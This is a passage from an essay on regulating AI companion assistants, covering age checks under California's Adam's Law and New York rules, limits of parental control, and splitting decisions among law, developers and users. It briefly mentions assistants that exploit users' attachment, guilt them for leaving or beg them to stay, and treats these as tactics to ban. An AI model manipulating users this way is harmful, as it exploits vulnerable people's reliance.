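To protect minors, companies need to know which users are minors, and that affects adults too. Adam's Law requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). If Martin lived in California and his assistant's developer chose the second option, the assistant would cut him off after an hour until the developer knew he was an adult. New York requires companies to offer more than one way of checking age, including at least one that does not require government identification or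 that keeps the user anonymous. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check. Guessing age from what people write is less intrusive but sometimes wrong. The model that Namvarpour and colleagues used missed about a quarter of the teenage posts in a test of 1,000, though a company with a long history of conversations could presumably do better.

Parental control has limits. A gay teenager with hostile parents, or one whose father hits her, may have good reason to talk to an assistant her parents can't switch off. Adam's Law allows for this to some extent. When a child is in imminent danger of self-harm, a company can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent, and it must not alert a parent if doing so could put the child at serious risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related objection to a California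 social media law signed on the same day. It warned that the law would cut young people off from essential information and experiences, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. That objection is weaker against a two-hour limit than against a ban, and it gets stronger as children get older, because a default that suits a ten-year-old would be insulting to someone almost old enough to vote.

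An assistant can reasonably do more for most minors than it should for Martin. It can suggest talking to a parent, friend or teacher without first learning whether the child wants more company. But Campos-Castillo warns against protecting only minors, because adults also become vulnerable when they leave home or retire and lose the people they used to see every day. These adults need protection from exploitation as much as teenagers do, but no one has a parent's authority over how they spend their time.

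### Dividing the job

Users, developers and regulators could share the decision, since each is good at something different. The law would set minimum requirements that no company or user could waive: assistants must not exploit attachment, must be easy to leave, must respond competently in a crisis, and must follow stricter rules with children. Within those limits, the developer would choose the default for users who have expressed no preference, and would publish its choice and test results. Users could then change the default in either direction, or bind themselves to something stricter. In Martin's case, the law would stop the assistant from making him feel guilty for leaving, the developer might have it ask once whether he wanted the change to last, and Martin could tell it to drop the subject for good.

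Lecher reports that OpenAI supports Adam's Law, which suggests that at least one large company would accept a minimum standard of this kind. A developer that has already given up manipulative tactics loses nothing when its rivals have to do the same. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than small ones, and the Californian law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032. The exemption protects new competitors, but it may also cover some of the companion apps that most need an audit.

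The arrangement depends on telling warmth from flattery, and good listening from encouraging reliance, which is much harder than recognising a chatbot that begs a user not to go. A vague law would lead cautious companies to make their assistants cold to everyone, including a housebound user awake at three in the morning. If the law instead listed particular tactics, companies could invent others. Listing tactics and updating the list from complaints is probably still better, since it at least tells developers what they have to stop doing.

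Most people would still live under the middle layer, the company's default, which has the least democratic authority. Publishing the default helps only if somebody checks it, so outside researchers would need enough access to test whether an assistant treats a user who gives up time with other people the same way as one who gives up time alone. Companies might also assume that meeting the legal minimum is enough. A determined user can avoid the whole arrangement by running a freely available model on their own computer, where no company's default applies and regulators are unlikely to look.

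A law against exploitation would also do little about the loss of contact that Zhao and colleagues found, because ordinary help with tasks doesn't break it. Users are unlikely to look for a setting to fix a loss they haven't noticed. Only developers have the records to investigate the loss on a large scale, and nobody currently requires them to.
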